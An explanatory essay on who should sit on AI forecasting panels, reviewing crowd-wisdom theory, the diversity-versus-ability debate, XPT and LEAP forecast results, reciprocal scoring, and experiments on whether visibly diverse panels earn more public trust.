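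*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) reaches the same conclusion with a more general model, which allows for bias, unequal skill and unequal weights. It finds that a crowd does best when its members' errors are as negatively correlated as possible, although people often assume that independence is ideal. The paper compares this to hedging an investment by buying an asset that does well when the others do badly. In the model, averaging is also better than relying on the single best member, unless the organiser can identify that person with certainty.

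Davis-Stober and colleagues use squared error, and they warn that another measure, such as absolute error, could change their results. The condition above also applies only to means. An unusual forecast often moves the median less than the mean, as the economist's did on the revenue question, so reporting medians would tend to reduce both the benefit when the unusual forecaster is right and the harm when she is wrong.

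### The theorem that diversity can beat ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) that a team picked at random from a varied pool of intelligent problem solvers can beat a team of the pool's best performers. This is a much bolder claim than the error identity supports. Advocates of diversity in hiring and politics have often cited the result. Hong and Page used "diversity" to mean differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions, not necessarily differences of race, gender or age, according to the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*.

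A "problem solver" in their theorem is a fixed rule that takes one possible answer and returns another. Romaniega sets out the assumptions, some of which Hong and Page left implicit. The main ones are these:

- Everyone grades answers in the same way, no two answers get the same grade, and one answer is best.
- No solver ever makes an answer worse, and using the same solver twice achieves no more than using it once.
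- Every solver sometimes gets stuck short of the best answer.
- Whenever a solver gets stuck short of the best answer, another solver in the pool can improve on it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.
- A team works in relay, with each member improving on the last answer until nobody can.
- The organiser can draw any number of identical copies of each solver.

Under these assumptions, a large enough random team will outperform an equally large team of the best solvers from a larger random draw.

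An example adapted from Romaniega shows why. Four possible answers have grades of 25, 50, 75 and 100. Anna can improve a 25 to a 50 and a 75 to a 100, but she gets stuck at 50. Ben can only improve a 50 to a 75, and Carl can only improve a 25 to a 50. If they are equally likely to start from any of the four answers, Anna is the best solver, with an average final grade of 75 against about 69 for each of the others. Ten copies of Anna would still get stuck at 50, but Anna and Ben together always reach 100, because Ben can improve the 50 to a 75 and Anna can then improve the 75 to a 100.

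Carl is as able as Ben and also differs from Anna, but he adds nothing to her work because she can already do everything he can. A difference is useful when it lets someone make progress where the rest of the team is stuck. This is like having a low or negative C on a forecasting panel, because in both cases a candidate's value depends on who is already there.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the computer simulation that accompanied it. She first showed that the theorem was false as Hong and Page had stated it, because they had not ruled out ties. If two answers have the same grade, solvers can pass the problem back and forth without making progress. Her counterexample needs only three solvers and four answers. Ruling out ties fixes this flaw, so this is the least damaging of her objections.

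She also argued that the corrected theorem is trivial. Hong and Page assume that the best solver sometimes fails and that the whole pool together never does, and it follows almost immediately that the whole pool beats copies of the best solver. The best team consists of copies because of how the teams are drawn. If the pool has six solvers, for example, the random team might be picked by rolling a die fifty times, and it will almost certainly include all six. The best team is then picked by rolling the die 10,000 times and keeping the best fifty, who will almost certainly all be copies of the same solver. Employers and people recruiting forecasters don't choose between teams like these.

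The simulation drew its teams from 6,840 different solvers, without using copies. Each solver searched for the largest number on a ring of 2,000 by trying three step sizes between 1 and 20 in a fixed order. A team of ten random solvers beat a team of the ten best, and Thompson reproduced this result. But teams she built to have the highest possible diversity score did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that the random teams had benefited from randomness, which often helps search algorithms, and not from diversity.

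The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the diversity interpretation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), arguing that the failure of Thompson's argument shows the need to be clearer about how to measure diversity. The diversity score in the simulation looks like a poor measure. It counts how many positions differ between two lists of steps, so a solver that tries steps of 1, 2 and 3 counts as completely different from one that tries 3, 1 and 2, although both use the same three steps. Thompson's maximally diverse teams may therefore have been less varied in the ways that help a search.

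In a broader reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Kuehn rejects her mathematical criticisms as wrong, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and accuses her of not appreciating how social scientists use mathematics. Kuehn still sees considerable value in her discussion of randomisation. A simple theorem can still be useful if it shows that something is possible, and Hong and Page described a way for a diverse team to win. However, they did not show how often real teams meet their assumptions.

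Romaniega sides with Thompson and offers a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity. He gives the diverse team one member who makes the answer worse in one situation, and he lets a team stop when two members keep undoing each other's changes. As a result, the able team always finds the best answer, while the diverse team sometimes doesn't. His result depends on its assumptions as much as Hong and Page's did, because he also guarantees that someone on the able team can always make progress. Together, the two theorems mainly show how much the conclusion depends on small changes to the rules.

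After replicating the computer models, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) concluded in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

A more basic difficulty for forecasting panels is that Hong and Page assume people can recognize a better answer as soon as they see it, as they often can with a piece of code or a route on a map. Forecasters cannot tell whether 70 is an improvement on 30 until they know the outcome. A panel that averages its forecasts also has no way to reject a contribution that makes the answer worse, such as the member's forecast of 70 when the truth was 20. The error identity and the condition for a newcomer are much better guides to who should join such a panel.

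### Evidence from real groups

The condition describes the errors a newcomer would need to make, but it doesn't establish who makes them or whether people of different backgrounds err differently. Stephanie de Oliveira Chen and Richard Nisbett tested both social diversity (such as differences in gender, race and religion) and cognitive diversity (differences in how people think and judge). According to the University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions*, participants completed nine judgement tasks, including predicting the points in a football game and the votes for presidential candidates. The researchers then made small crowds by averaging the estimates of eight randomly chosen people at a time.

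More diverse crowds were only marginally more accurate, so recruiting people for their sex or background may do little to reduce C. But forecasting AI is very different from forecasting football scores and elections, and people from different countries may disagree more about AI because it has reached them to different degrees.

Political outlook should be a stronger test, since partisans often disagree about facts as well as values. In *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) studied networks in which people communicated only with members of their own party. Seeing one another's views made participants more accurate and reduced polarisation. According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, Becker cautioned that the participants were motivated to be accurate, and that groups who want to stir up controversy might behave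 differently.

The experiment varied whether people learned from others, but each group stayed politically uniform. The result therefore shows that a uniform group can improve when its members learn from each other, but not that it does as well as a mixed one. Paid forecasters with prizes for accuracy are probably more like these participants than like people arguing on social media.

Letting members see each other's forecasts doesn't always reduce error, because it can make their errors more alike, and averaging cannot remove shared errors. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect depends on both how the initial estimates are distributed and how centralised the network is. A discussion format that improves one panel's accuracy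 could therefore harm another's if the initial forecasts are distributed differently.

Wikipedia provides evidence in favour of politically mixed groups. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2019) studied about 233,000 articles on politics, social issues and science. It scored each editor from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), based on how much text they had added to articles about American liberalism and conservatism. The variance of these scores measured how polarised an article's editors were. An algorithm graded the articles' quality in six classes, from "stub" to "featured article".

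More polarised teams had better articles. Raising the variance of the editors' scores by one unit multiplied the odds of a higher grade by almost 19 for political articles, about 2 for social issues and slightly less than 2 for science. The effect is usually smaller than these figures suggest, because one unit is the largest possible difference in variance, between a team with identical scores and a team split evenly between the two extremes. The variance across all editors of political articles was 0.04, and if the regression uses the same scale, a rise of 0.04 would multiply the odds by only about 1.12.

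Shi and colleagues did not assign editors to teams, so those who choose to work with political opponents may be better editors to begin with. The measures are also rough. The editors' scores correlated at only 0.35 with the party allegiance that 28 of them gave in a survey, and the algorithm picks the right quality class about 63% of the time. Still, the researchers controlled for article length, the number of edits, and the number and experience of the editors.

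Polarised teams argued at greater length but less abusively, and they appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules on matters such as neutrality and original research. An editor who disagrees can remove a weak claim or demand a source for it. A panel that only averages its members' numbers has no equivalent, so if polarised teams do better because their members challenge one another, an AI panel may need structured discussion to get the same benefit. The study also measured the quality of encyclopedia articles, which is different from forecast error. Political diversity was most strongly related to quality in political articles, where it was most relevant to the subject. This finding bears most directly on whom to recruit, and for an AI panel the closest equivalent would be disagreement about AI itself.

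*The wisdom of select crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2014) examined how much an organiser gains by choosing judges for skill. In simulations and 90 existing data sets, crowds of only five knowledgeable judges were very accurate across a wide range of settings. The study varied the skill and size of the crowds, but did not deliberately vary their members' backgrounds or outlooks.

The panel of ten helps to explain why this works. With error variances of 100 and correlations of 0.6, five members chosen at random would have a mean squared error of 68, only slightly worse than 64 for all ten, because the members share most of their error. If the organiser can find five whose error variance is 80, the mean squared error falls to about 54. Small crowds lose more when members' errors are less alike. If all the errors were independent, going from ten members to five would double the mean squared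 error from 10 to 20, and choosing five with an error variance of 80 would only bring it down to 16.

Choosing for skill also requires a way to rank people, and Duke University's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* makes this a condition of its advice on select crowds. An organiser can rank superforecasters, but not yet most AI experts.

The test closest to a forecasting panel used only language models. In Schneider and Schramm's *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), groups of three models gave probabilities on 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. The mixed groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others contained three copies of one model. Each model made a forecast on its own, read the other two models' forecasts and reasoning, and then made another forecast. The researchers took the median of the three models'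 forecasts. They also varied whether the models received the same background information or different parts of it.

| Group | Background information | Brier score before discussion | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for each | 0.162 | 0.153 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for each | 0.171 | 0.177 |
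| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.169 | 0.170 |

Only the mixed groups improved after discussion. The improvement was statistically significant only in mixed groups with the same information (p = 0.014 on the Brier score), and that result would narrowly miss significance after a standard correction for running four tests. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies of one model share the same biases, so their errors are highly correlated and reading each other's reasoning gives them nothing new. The extra background information did not improve forecasts, so the mixed groups are unlikely to have gained by pooling facts.

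The mixed groups were also more accurate than the single-model groups before any discussion, but Schneider and Schramm did not test this difference. The single-model average includes Gemini groups, which did much worse than the rest. On log loss, a second measure that penalises confident mistakes more heavily, groups of three Claude models scored better than the mixed groups both before and after discussion. Each model's groups answered only about a third of the questions in that comparison, so the ranking is uncertain. If it holds, an organiser who already knew which model was best would have done better using three copies of it than mixing in the other two.

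## What do results from AI forecasting panels show about who should sit on them?

Two Forecasting Research Institute projects, LEAP and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), compare the kinds of people who might sit on an AI panel. Most of LEAP's questions are still open. The XPT ran from June to October 2022, and some of its questions now have scores.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

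The XPT brought together 169 people to forecast threats such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. About half were superforecasters and half were specialists in one of the threats. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Later the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated the questions again before each member submitted a new forecast. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the incentives rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

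The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant.

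The two groups did differ on AI. The institute looked up the probabilities each group had given in 2022 to four things that AI systems later achieved.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
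| Their score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, where lower is better. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The experts were less wrong, but neither group expected these results.

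The four outcomes are also weaker evidence than they seem. They all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones.

The climate questions complicate the case for experts, because both groups were too optimistic about green technology and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

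On all of these questions, specialists expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Some of the AI experts' advantage may therefore have come from a general tendency among specialists to expect fast progress in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI in those years.

### Track record, subject knowledge and combining forecasts

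These results weaken the case for giving someone a seat on general track record alone. Superforecasters mostly earned the title on geopolitical questions, where it is often accurate to assume that things will stay roughly as they are. The same assumption would have produced poor forecasts of AI benchmarks after 2022. If the British forecaster in the earlier example built his record on elections and wars, that record is weaker evidence of his skill at forecasting AI than the same number of scored questions about AI would be.

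Subject knowledge shouldn't guarantee a seat on a panel, since experts in the XPT were no more accurate overall than the other forecasters. The results give an organiser some reason to prefer AI specialists for questions about what AI systems will be able to do, but much less reason to prefer them for questions about wages, laws or wars, even when AI is involved.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms that the institute compared them with, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The choice of questions helped the algorithms, because many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so the comparison doesn't show that a trend line beats specialists on AI. The result still suggests that an organiser should score a trend line alongside the panel, because a member who can't improve on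 it adds little accuracy for the fee.

Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the two groups did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, a difference more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. The median slightly outperformed the assumption of no change but didn't beat the trend line. This gain came from pooling many competent forecasts, and a panel of only superforecasters or only experts might have achieved much of it.

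The institute also tested educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament, which is strong evidence that public members would not be good individual forecasters. As the previous section explained, they could still improve an average if their errors ran in the opposite direction from everyone else's. LEAP offers some evidence about the direction of their errors.

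### LEAP's professions mostly agree

Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of LEAP's computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy experts, and these were rarely statistically significant.

Individual experts disagreed a great deal. A quarter of them gave a probability above 81% that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and another quarter gave a probability below 30%. Mathematicians had solved only one of these famous problems when LEAP began. The top quarter of experts also expected AI-discovered drugs to account for more than half of 2040 sales of newly approved American drugs, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%.

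Profession is therefore a poor guide to what a candidate expects from AI. An organiser who replaces a computer scientist with an economist to get a different view may well get the same one. Asking both for trial forecasts would be more informative.

Panel members can also give similar forecasts for different reasons. In LEAP's fourth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some members attributed high technology valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble. Others expected AI agents to let companies earn much more without hiring. Two people with these views could give the same valuation for 2026 but disagree sharply about what would follow if the market fell. Selecting members only for the spread of their forecasts on one question would miss this kind of diversity.

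Murphy and colleagues also checked whether effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had too much influence. Many of its members regard AI as a serious threat to humanity. People with ties to the movement were 14% of LEAP's sampling frame but 28% of its respondents, so they responded at about 2.4 times the rate of everyone else. Reweighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the results.

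That is reassuring about LEAP's headline figures, but it doesn't show that effective altruists think like the other experts. Suppose they put the chance of some event at 80% on average and everyone else puts it at 60%. With the movement at 28% of the panel, the mean is

0.28 × 80 + 0.72 × 60 = 65.6%

and with the movement cut back to 14% it is

0.14 × 80 + 0.86 × 60 = 62.8%

Even a gap of 20 points between the groups changes the result by less than 3 points. LEAP usually reports medians, for which the arithmetic is slightly different, but medians can also hide a real difference between a minority and the rest. The overrepresentation probably has little effect on the accuracy of the aggregate. However, a sceptical reader who learns that the movement's share doubled between the invitation list and the panel may still trust LEAP less, whatever the reweighted figures are.

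### Errors the groups share

Even when forecasters from different professions agree, they can all be wrong. AI progress has already exceeded, or nearly exceeded, several LEAP forecasts. Todd (2026) compared the panel's forecasts with events up to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, a writer on AI who joined LEAP in August 2025, graded his own forecasts along with everyone else's.

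Two of the forecasts in the table below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's own posts. One covers the fourth survey, which closed in December 2025. The other, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covers the eighth, which ran in April and May 2026.

| Question | Median LEAP forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
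| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

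In the third row, the length of a software task is the time a human expert would need to complete it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, added the 3.1-hour result three days before the survey closed. That result was just above the public's forecast and just below the other two forecasts, with more than seven months of the year left.

The programming result is less solid than it looks because, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. A score of 33% means five were solved. Todd gives a higher score, 53% by the end of 2025. With either score, the median expert's forecast was too low within weeks.

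A table of overtaken forecasts like this one makes a panel look more biased towards slow progress than it is, because a forecast that is too low can fail years before its deadline, as the one for FrontierMath did, while a forecast that is too high can't fail until the deadline arrives. Questions whose deadlines have passed are better evidence. Progress was underestimated on one of these too. According to Todd, most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. He also says most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Forecasters as a group seem to have underestimated how capable AI systems would become and how much money they would make, but not, so far, how much they would affect the wider economy.

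Publishing in the field did not keep people from underestimating AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. If mathematicians confirm the proof, which could take years, that estimate will have been nearly three decades too late. The median expert on LEAP, who gave a 60% chance by 2040, will look much more accurate.

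Including the public would also have made the panel's average FrontierMath forecast less accurate. Murphy and colleagues' experts expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the public expected 50%. The experts' forecast was 19 points below the score AI has already reached, and the mean of the two forecasts, 62.5%, was 31.5 points below it. Averaging increased the error because both forecasts were too low and the public's was lower. On questions like this, accuracy gives no reason to include people who share the general public's expectations in the aggregate.

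That result concerns the American public and a mathematics benchmark. It is not evidence about a call-centre worker's forecast of what her own employer will automate, because LEAP did not choose its public members for that kind of knowledge. Murphy and colleagues also found that the two groups' forecasts overlapped a good deal. When they compared a random expert with a random member of the public, the expert predicted faster progress only 16% more often than chance.

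People with an unusual view of AI overestimated the progress that most of LEAP had underestimated. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described an extremely rapid takeoff in AI capabilities. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and estimated that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they revised to about 75% in July 2026. A panel that included such people might well have come closer to the truth on benchmarks.

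This is the best example so far of how diverse worldviews could lower a panel's error, but it depends on hindsight. An organiser in 2025 could also have added people who thought AI progress was about to stop, which would have made the panel worse. The fast forecasters also weren't too fast about everything. Their scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

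### Superforecasters have since changed their minds

Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in 2022, and slightly faster progress when LEAP began in 2025. By the spring of 2026 the difference had narrowed, and on some questions it had reversed. The eighth survey repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, rated on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' increase from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

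Superforecasters also thought AI would be able to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037.

Members of a panel that meets every month serve for years, so how fast they learn matters as well as what they believe at the start. After underestimating AI, superforecasters seem to have revised their views upwards more than anyone else. Their new forecasts may not be accurate, and most of these questions are still open. Still, rejecting superforecasters because of their 2022 forecasts would mean judging them on opinions that many no longer hold.

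LEAP's fifth survey asked superforecasters when AI would beat their own benchmark on ForecastBench, a test the Forecasting Research Institute uses to compare AI systems with human forecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* rejects the word "bullish" for their answers and argues that the institute's full report is much more nuanced than its summary. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably drawn level.

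Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim that AI systems match superforecasters, because the comparison uses human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable. The claim is also only that AI systems match superforecasters, not that they beat them. If they do match them, an organiser could fill the seat reserved for general track record with software and give the human seats to people who know something the software doesn't.

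### Forecasts for 2050 and 2100

Many people consult AI forecasting panels about outcomes decades away, and disagreement about these can be enormous. For one project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The balance between the two groups on such a panel could affect its aggregate forecast more than any evidence that emerges during its discussions.

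The XPT's organisers hoped that short-run accuracy would show whom to believe. They divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' forecasts of risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these long-run forecasts were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

In the XPT, the forecasters who were most accurate in the short run had no distinctive view of the long run. If they had put the risk from AI far below everyone else, an organiser could have argued for recruiting more people like them, on the assumption that short-run skill carries over. As it is, neither side can use the results to make such an argument, even if short-run skill carries over perfectly.

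Skill on short-run questions may still help with long-run ones, but nobody can measure that until long-run questions resolve. Thirty-eight questions are also a noisy test of skill, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. The Forecasting Research Institute expects to learn more in 2030, when the next batch of XPT questions resolves and it can check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years make different long-run forecasts from everyone else.

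LEAP now collects long-range forecasts too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median member of the public said 35%. The public may be underestimating AI again, or the specialists may be exaggerating the danger. These forecasts can't be scored yet, so an organiser can't use measured accuracy to reject the public's view on questions like this one.

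For very small risks, the form of the question can matter more than who answers it, so even a well-chosen panel could give a wrong answer. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. The median was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given the odds of events such as being struck by lightning as a guide. The first estimate is about 750,000 times the second, a much larger gap than the one between the worried and sceptical groups.

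### Scoring forecasters against each other

Prizes for accuracy give forecasters little incentive on a question about 2100, because few of them will be alive when the prizes are awarded. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, where feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

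Reciprocal scoring is one way round this. Organisers reward a forecaster for predicting what another group of forecasters will say, which they can check at once. The XPT used it for distant questions and rewarded accuracy on those that would resolve soon. In a simple version, if r is a member's prediction and m is the other group's median forecast, her penalty is

(r − m)²

This is meant to encourage honest work. If a forecaster thinks the other group is careful and has seen the same evidence, she should expect it to arrive at roughly the most defensible answer, so her best strategy is to find that answer herself.

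The method fails when a member knows that she disagrees with most people. Suppose the economist from Nairobi believes that AI will eliminate half of the world's call-centre jobs by 2045, but expects the other group's median to be 20%. If she is right about the median, her penalty is 900 for answering 50% and zero for answering 20%. The method therefore discourages the independent judgement that would have justified choosing her on grounds of accuracy.

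Reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers, cannot detect an error that everybody shares. A superforecaster who had predicted in 2022 that other superforecasters would give AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold by mid-2025 would have had a perfect reciprocal score. AI did win gold, so 2.3% as a forecast of the event itself earned a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. If the target group had been the experts, a perfect reciprocal score would have required an answer of 8.6%. A high reciprocal score can show that someone understands the other forecasters, but an organiser who uses it to assign seats will tend to recruit people who think like the target group.

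Other long-run questions resolve by what people will say in the future. One XPT question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. In its eighth survey, LEAP relied on the judgement of many more people by asking for the chance that more than half of its own panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and expected it in 2050 if it happens.

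The institute defined AGI for the voters as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This narrows the room for disagreement but doesn't eliminate it, because nobody will test a system in every occupation.

Membership could then decide the outcome. LEAP had 339 experts in 2025, 76 of them from industry. If that panel later voted on whether AGI exists, and 70% of the industry staff and 45% of everyone else said it did, the total would be 50.6% and the question would resolve "yes". If the institute had recruited only 40 people from industry, the same opinions would give 48.3% and the answer would be "no". The doubled share of effective altruists, which barely affected LEAP's forecasts, could also swing a vote this close.

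Panellists who vote will in effect be grading their own earlier forecasts. One member among hundreds has little influence over whether her own forecast is judged correct, but members who share an outlook are likely to make the same forecast and vote the same way.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

The problems with this kind of question became public in November 2025, soon after LEAP released its first results. A dispute arose over LEAP's question about what share of its panellists will choose the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios at the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

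Some critics objected that the scenarios gave no option to people who expected less progress than the slow one described. In that scenario, AI handled about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. One of the paper's authors replied that members only had to pick the best match, so "slow" covered anything slower, and added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

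The more damaging objection was that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think her 90% likely to win. Two imaginary panellists show how this applies to LEAP:

- Anna thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be unmistakably rapid, in which case every panellist will choose "rapid". Otherwise none will.
- Ben is certain that progress will be ambiguous, that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid", and that most of the others will choose "moderate".

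Anna and Ben both expect "rapid" to get 23% of the votes on average, but Anna gives it a 23% chance of being the panel's choice and Ben gives it none. Anna might not answer 23%, because she thinks the most likely share is zero. Readers therefore cannot tell from the answers alone how probable the panel thinks rapid progress is.

The author at first defended the format, which lets the institute reward good answers to a question with no objective resolution and relies on the idea that a crowd's later judgement will be close to the truth. But the objection stood, and a blogger called titotal helped convince the Forecasting Research Institute of the error. By early December the institute had revised both the paper and its launch post. In both, it now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario, so the figure is a forecast about the panel as well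 as about AI.

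## Do people trust a panel more when its members are diverse?

The objections to LEAP's scenarios were about how the institute had worded a question, so a panel with different members might have drawn the same complaints. Researchers have tested whether membership itself affects trust by showing people the same advice and changing only what they learn about the advisers, who have included expert panels, central bankers, science boards and legislatures. None of these experiments used an AI forecasting panel, so their usefulness to an organiser depends on how closely the group in each one resembles such a panel. They also measure only perceived legitimacy.

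### Expert panels in Britain

*Beyond Neutrality*, by Krishnan, Bertsou and Zenklusen, reports two preregistered experiments in the UK, with 2,503 and 3,500 participants. Participants read short descriptions of expert panels that varied in socioeconomic diversity, shown by the cities and towns members came from, and in cognitive diversity, shown by the range of disciplines.

Both kinds of diversity raised trust, though less among right-leaning participants. People from lower socioeconomic backgrounds trusted the panels less overall. In another *Beyond Neutrality* abstract, Zenklusen, Krishnan and Bertsou report that the second experiment had 3,000 participants, and they also mention six focus groups in England.

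The abstracts describe the effects as statistically significant but do not give their size, and in samples this large a small effect can be significant. If half of the 2,503 participants had read about a diverse panel and half about a uniform one, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations would have been significant. Krishnan and colleagues also argue that signalling diversity preserves the credibility of experts "without compromising epistemic integrity". The claim about epistemic integrity needs other evidence, because their experiments measured trust and not the quality of advice.

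These results favour giving the sixth seat in the earlier example to the labour economist from Nairobi, who would add a discipline and a place of origin that outsiders can see in a list of members. However, the experiments varied members' home towns, and the British public may react differently to an expert from another country than to one from a poorer British town.

People might also care less about who sits on a panel when they like its conclusions. In a third abstract with the same main title, Zenklusen and Krishnan describe a test of this with 3,200 people in Britain and Switzerland. They varied whether the panel was diverse and whether its recommendation was desirable. The abstract doesn't report the result, but experiments on other bodies provide some evidence.

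### The Federal Reserve's forecasts

The experiment closest to a forecasting panel used real forecasts from members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. The members regularly publish their expectations for unemployment and inflation. In August and September 2020, D'Acunto, Fuster and Weber showed these forecasts to a sample of Americans (*Diverse Policy Committees Can Reach Underrepresented Groups*, 2021). The experiment had 9,140 participants, including a control group that saw no forecast.

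Each forecast appeared with the photograph, name and title of one of three committee members: Thomas Barkin, a white man; Raphael Bostic, a Black man; or Mary Daly, a white woman. The numbers were the same whichever photograph people saw. Participants then gave probabilities for different levels of unemployment a year ahead. The committee's median forecast was 9.3% for 2020 and 6.5% for 2021, so the researchers counted people as agreeing with it if they thought 5–8% or 8–11% was the most likely range.

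Among white women, 32% of those who saw no forecast gave an answer in line with the committee's. Among those who saw the forecast, the share was 48% with Barkin's photograph, 52% with Daly's and 56% with Bostic's. The forecast made a larger difference (16 points) than the choice of photograph (4 to 8 points). Among Black women, the choice of photograph made the larger difference. The forecast with Barkin's photograph raised agreement by 4 points, and agreement was 6 points higher with Bostic's photograph than with Barkin's, and 11 points higher with Daly's.

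White men gave much the same answers whichever photograph they saw, which is encouraging for organisers who worry that making a panel visibly diverse will lose as much trust as it gains. The photographs also made little difference to inflation forecasts. D'Acunto and colleagues could not tell whether this was chance or whether people think diverse viewpoints matter more for unemployment, which affects some groups much more than others.

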